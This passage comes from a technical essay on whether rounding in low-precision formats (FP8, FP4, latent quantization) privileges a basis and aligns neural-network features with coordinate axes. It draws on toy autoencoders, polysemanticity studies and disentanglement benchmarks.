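(*D*⁴/1152) Σ *Lᵢᵢⱼⱼ* − (*D*⁴/2880) Σ *Lᵢᵢᵢᵢ*

where the subscripts mark derivatives of the loss, and the left sum runs over all pairs of coordinates, including each coordinate with itself. That sum is the same in every rotated basis. The right sum isn't.

Suppose the loss depends on *x* only through *z* = *u* · *x*, where *u* is a unit vector. The right sum is then *f*⁗(*z*) · Σ *uᵢ*⁴, where *f*⁗ is the fourth derivative of the loss with respect to *z*. Σ *uᵢ*⁴ equals 1 if *u* lies on an axis and 1/*d* if *u* is spread evenly over all *d* coordinates. Aligning *u* with an axis lowers the loss where *f*⁗ is positive and raises it where *f*⁗ is negative.

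For a yes-or-no prediction with the usual loss log(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), the fourth derivative is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 6*p* + 6*p*²)

where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. It is positive when *p* is above 0.79 or below 0.21, and negative in between. Confident predictions therefore favour the axes slightly, whether right or wrong, while uncertain ones favour spreading. Over a whole dataset these pressures partly cancel.

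The terms that depend on the axes are also tiny when *D* is small. With *D* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the ordinary noise penalty is about 10⁻⁴, and the axis-dependent part is about 24,000 times smaller. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit integers over the same range multiplies *D* by about 18 and *D*⁴ by more than 100,000, so the axis-dependent part could matter at 4 bits. But software normally sets *D* from the largest entry, so spreading a large feature across more coordinates lowers *D*². This second-order effect will usually outweigh the fourth-order one.

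### Where the noise model fails

The calculations so far treat rounding error as random, but rounding to the nearest value always gives the same error for the same input. The averaging that favours spread-out features relies on the errors in different coordinates being unrelated. If a single feature is spread evenly and nothing else is present, all entries have the same magnitude and the same relative error. The errors then line up with the feature instead of cancelling, so its relative error is the same as it would be on one axis. Spreading helps only when other features vary the entries enough to make their errors unrelated.

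Very coarse rounding also erases entries that always stay below half a gap, and no later layer can recover them from the rounded vector.

A network can also avoid deterministic error by using only values that the format represents exactly, but it can't avoid independent Gaussian noise through its choice of activations. Using only exact values would help little with the 253 distinct values of E4M3, because the error is already small, but it could help a lot with ten values. It also gives individual coordinates a role that the small-noise formulas don't capture.

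### Noise that moves features onto neurons

A toy autoencoder in the 2023 post *Incidental polysemanticity* shows how features that could point in any direction end up on single neurons. The network compresses its input into a hidden layer and reconstructs it with the same weights. When feature *i* is active alone, the hidden vector is *Wᵢ*, and the output for feature *j* is ReLU(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating all the *Wᵢ* together doesn't change the output, much as in an idealized residual stream.

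The network then gets a penalty of λ times the sum of the hidden layer's absolute values, which breaks the symmetry. Leaving out constant factors and interference between features, reconstruction makes each weight *Wᵢₖ* grow at the rate (1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²) · *Wᵢₖ*, while the penalty shrinks it at the constant rate λ. Weights larger than

λ / (1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)

grow and the others shrink. As *Wᵢ* approaches unit length the threshold rises, removing more and more weights until one neuron carries the whole feature.

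*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) found that noise in the hidden layer can take the place of the penalty. Noise with negative excess kurtosis pushes features onto single neurons. Uniform rounding error has this property, so a toy network of this kind directly illustrates how the shape of an error, rather than its size, can privilege a basis.

The ReLU at the output makes the shape matter more than the fourth-order term suggests. Let *z* be the noise that reaches the output of an inactive feature, *s*² its variance, and *b* the overlap between that feature's direction and the active one. When *b* is small compared with *s*, the average squared error is

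average of ReLU(*b* + *z*)² ≈ *s*²/2 + *b* · (average of |*z*|) + *b*²/2

The network can lower this error by making the overlap slightly negative, and it gains more when |*z*| is larger on average. With uniform noise in each neuron, |*z*| averages 0.866*s* for a feature on one neuron and about 0.798*s* for a feature spread over many, so the gain from a given negative overlap is about 8.5% larger on an axis. This advantage shrinks in proportion to *D* rather than *D*⁴ because ReLU has a sharp corner, which a smooth expansion cannot describe. Many recent transformers use smooth activation functions, such as SwiGLU, so fine rounding would not have the same effect in them.

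In the toy model, features can align with neurons and still share them. Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and if the signs are opposite, the output can still tell them apart. With *n* features and *m* neurons, chance alone gives about *n*²/(4*m*) such pairs, or 16 for 256 features and 1,024 neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that experiments matched the predicted trend. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating perpendicular features away from the axes also makes neurons respond to several features, without making the features overlap. Counting features per neuron is therefore a poor measure of whether rounding has moved the features.

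Noise can also strengthen an architecture's existing bias toward particular axes. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to images and trained a network with 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct the clean versions. The noise had the same distribution in every direction, so it could not favour any axes. Yet as the noise increased, fewer neurons were active for each image, and many learned to detect edges at particular places and angles.

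Their explanation is that noise in a neuron's input raises its output more than it lowers it, because ReLU cuts off negative values. For noise with standard deviation *t*, the output rises by 0.40*t* on average if the neuron is exactly at the threshold, but by only 0.008*t* if its input is 2*t* below. Training therefore gives neurons negative biases, which keep them off and block the noise unless a feature is strong enough to push them well past the threshold. Two neurons with similar weights also pass on correlated noise, which favours neurons that specialize in different features.

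The activation function supplied the axes in this experiment, so the results don't show that noise alone can privilege a basis, but they do show the limits of small-noise formulas. Earlier work had reduced noisy training to a single penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. But Bricken and colleagues note that training with that penalty alone produces neither sparse activity nor edge detectors.

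### Latent quantization

The clearest case of rounding that shapes features comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each entry of a representation correspond to one independent property of the data. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on pictures whose properties they knew but did not give the network as labels. Pictures in the Shapes3D dataset, for example, vary in six properties: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object shape, object size and camera angle.

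The encoder turns each picture into a short vector with twice as many entries as the dataset has properties. Each entry is rounded to the nearest of ten values, which the network learns separately for that entry. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the rounded vector alone. The rounding is the only part of the architecture that singles out individual entries. Without it, the network could absorb any rotation of the vector into the linear map (plus a bias) that ends the encoder and the one that begins the decoder.

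To measure the result, Hsu and colleagues calculate the share *Nᵢⱼ* of the information about property *i* that entry *j* provides. For each entry they take

(largest *Nᵢⱼ*) ÷ (sum of *Nᵢⱼ* over all properties)

and average over the entries that vary. After rescaling, this modularity score is 1 if every entry reflects only one property and 0 if every entry reflects all of them equally. A rotation that mixed the entries would lower it, so a high score is good evidence of alignment with the coordinates.

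| Model | Shapes3D | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, best weight decay | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Ten values per entry, no weight decay | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Ten values shared by all entries, with weight decay | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Ten values per entry, with weight decay | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Hsu and colleagues show one model that reached 0.99 on Shapes3D, but the average over repeated runs was 0.95. Both the plain and the quantized autoencoders used AdamW, so Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes can't explain the difference. Rounding alone produced most of the average improvement, and strong weight decay added the rest.

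Rotating the weights leaves their total squared size unchanged, so weight decay has no preferred axes here and its effect must come from interacting with the rounding. A small example suggests how. If two properties each have ten equally spaced values and each property has its own entry, ten levels per entry are enough. Rotating the entries by 45 degrees turns them into a sum and a difference, each of which takes 19 values. An even mixture of six such properties takes 55 values, which ten levels can't keep apart.

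A flexible encoder could still store the information in some other arrangement, because twelve entries with ten levels each give 10¹² possible codes, or about 40 bits, and identifying one of the 480,000 pictures in Shapes3D takes only 19. But a scrambled code needs a complicated decoder, and weight decay should discourage complicated decoders by penalizing large weights. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest map from a grid of codes to the data is close to the process that generated the data, though they say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does.

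*Complete or Sparse* (2026) found a similar combined effect without rounding. It trained small networks to recover five hidden variables, constraining each output separately to be non-negative. This constraint alone eventually aligned the outputs with the variables, but slowly and in a way that depended on the initial weights. Adding weight decay made alignment much faster and more reliable.

Weight decay isn't always so important. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues added latent quantization to a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Average modularity rose from 0.50 to 0.63 with rounding and weight decay, and to 0.61 with rounding but no weight decay.

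Changing the distribution that the codes are pulled towards can also break the symmetry, without quantizing to a grid. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) shows that the usual β-VAE objective, which pulls the codes towards a round Gaussian distribution, does not change when the codes rotate. Using a less symmetric distribution improved disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction quality. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian codes with discrete categories and attributes the resulting improvement in disentanglement to their grid structure, which weakens the rotational symmetry.

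The benchmarks probably overstate how well the method works, because their properties take discrete values and the pictures contain almost no noise, as the model assumes. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) adds that a fixed number of levels suits some properties better than others. Where a property had as many as 40 values, the quantized autoencoder used several entries to represent it. The paper's own method instead lets all entries share one set of values, as number formats do for all coordinates, and adds a penalty for statistical dependence between entries. In the table, sharing the values made no difference on Shapes3D but lowered the average over all four datasets.

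### How FP8 and FP4 layers differ

FP4 looks close to latent quantization if we consider only the number of levels. Its elements have 15 distinct values, while E4M3 has 253. The mixture of six properties would fit easily into FP8 but not into FP4. The table compares other conditions that could matter as much.

| Condition | Latent quantization | FP8 layer | NVFP4 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values per coordinate | 10 | 253 | 15, times a block scale |
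| All information passes through the rounded vector | yes | no | no |
| Spacing of the values | learned, the same for every input | often set by the largest entry in the tensor | set by the largest of 16 neighbours |
| Loss term that pulls activations towards representable values | yes | normally none | normally none |
| Coordinates available | two per property | probably fewer than the features | probably fewer than the features |

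In a transformer, the residual stream carries an unrounded copy of the vector past each layer. If one layer loses a small difference to rounding, a later layer can still use that difference if its own rounding keeps it. The latent autoencoder has no unrounded copy to fall back on, so it cannot recover a difference that its rounding removes.

How much a network gains from aligning features with coordinate axes also depends on the width of the stream. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates with typical size 1, a feature that accounts for 1% of the squared length has length 6.4. If the feature lies in a random direction, FP4 noise of about 0.11 per coordinate averages out to an error of about 0.11 along that direction, or 1.7% of the feature's size. If it lay on a single axis, the typical relative error would be about 11%. Each coordinate has few levels, but a feature spread over thousands of coordinates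 can take many more distinguishable values. With twelve entries for six properties, there is much less room for this averaging.

Adaptive scales weaken the parallel further. In latent quantization, each level keeps the same value for every picture, so the decoder can interpret it consistently. In NVFP4, the same activation can round to different numbers depending on its 15 neighbours, so a level means little by itself.

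The gradients differ as well. Hsu and colleagues' method and ordinary FP8 and FP4 training both use the straight-through estimator, so the estimator cannot by itself prevent rounding from shaping features. But Hsu and colleagues add two losses that ordinary FP8 and FP4 training lacks. One, a small loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the value it rounds to, and the other moves those values towards the outputs.

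Language models differ from the latent autoencoder less in weight decay than in how much room they have for separate features. They commonly use a weight decay of 0.1, within the range of 0.001 to 1 that Hsu and colleagues searched, although the same setting can have different effects in different networks. The latent autoencoder has enough room to give every property its own entry, so rounding and weight decay can produce that arrangement. A language model with features in superposition lacks that room, however coarse its number format.
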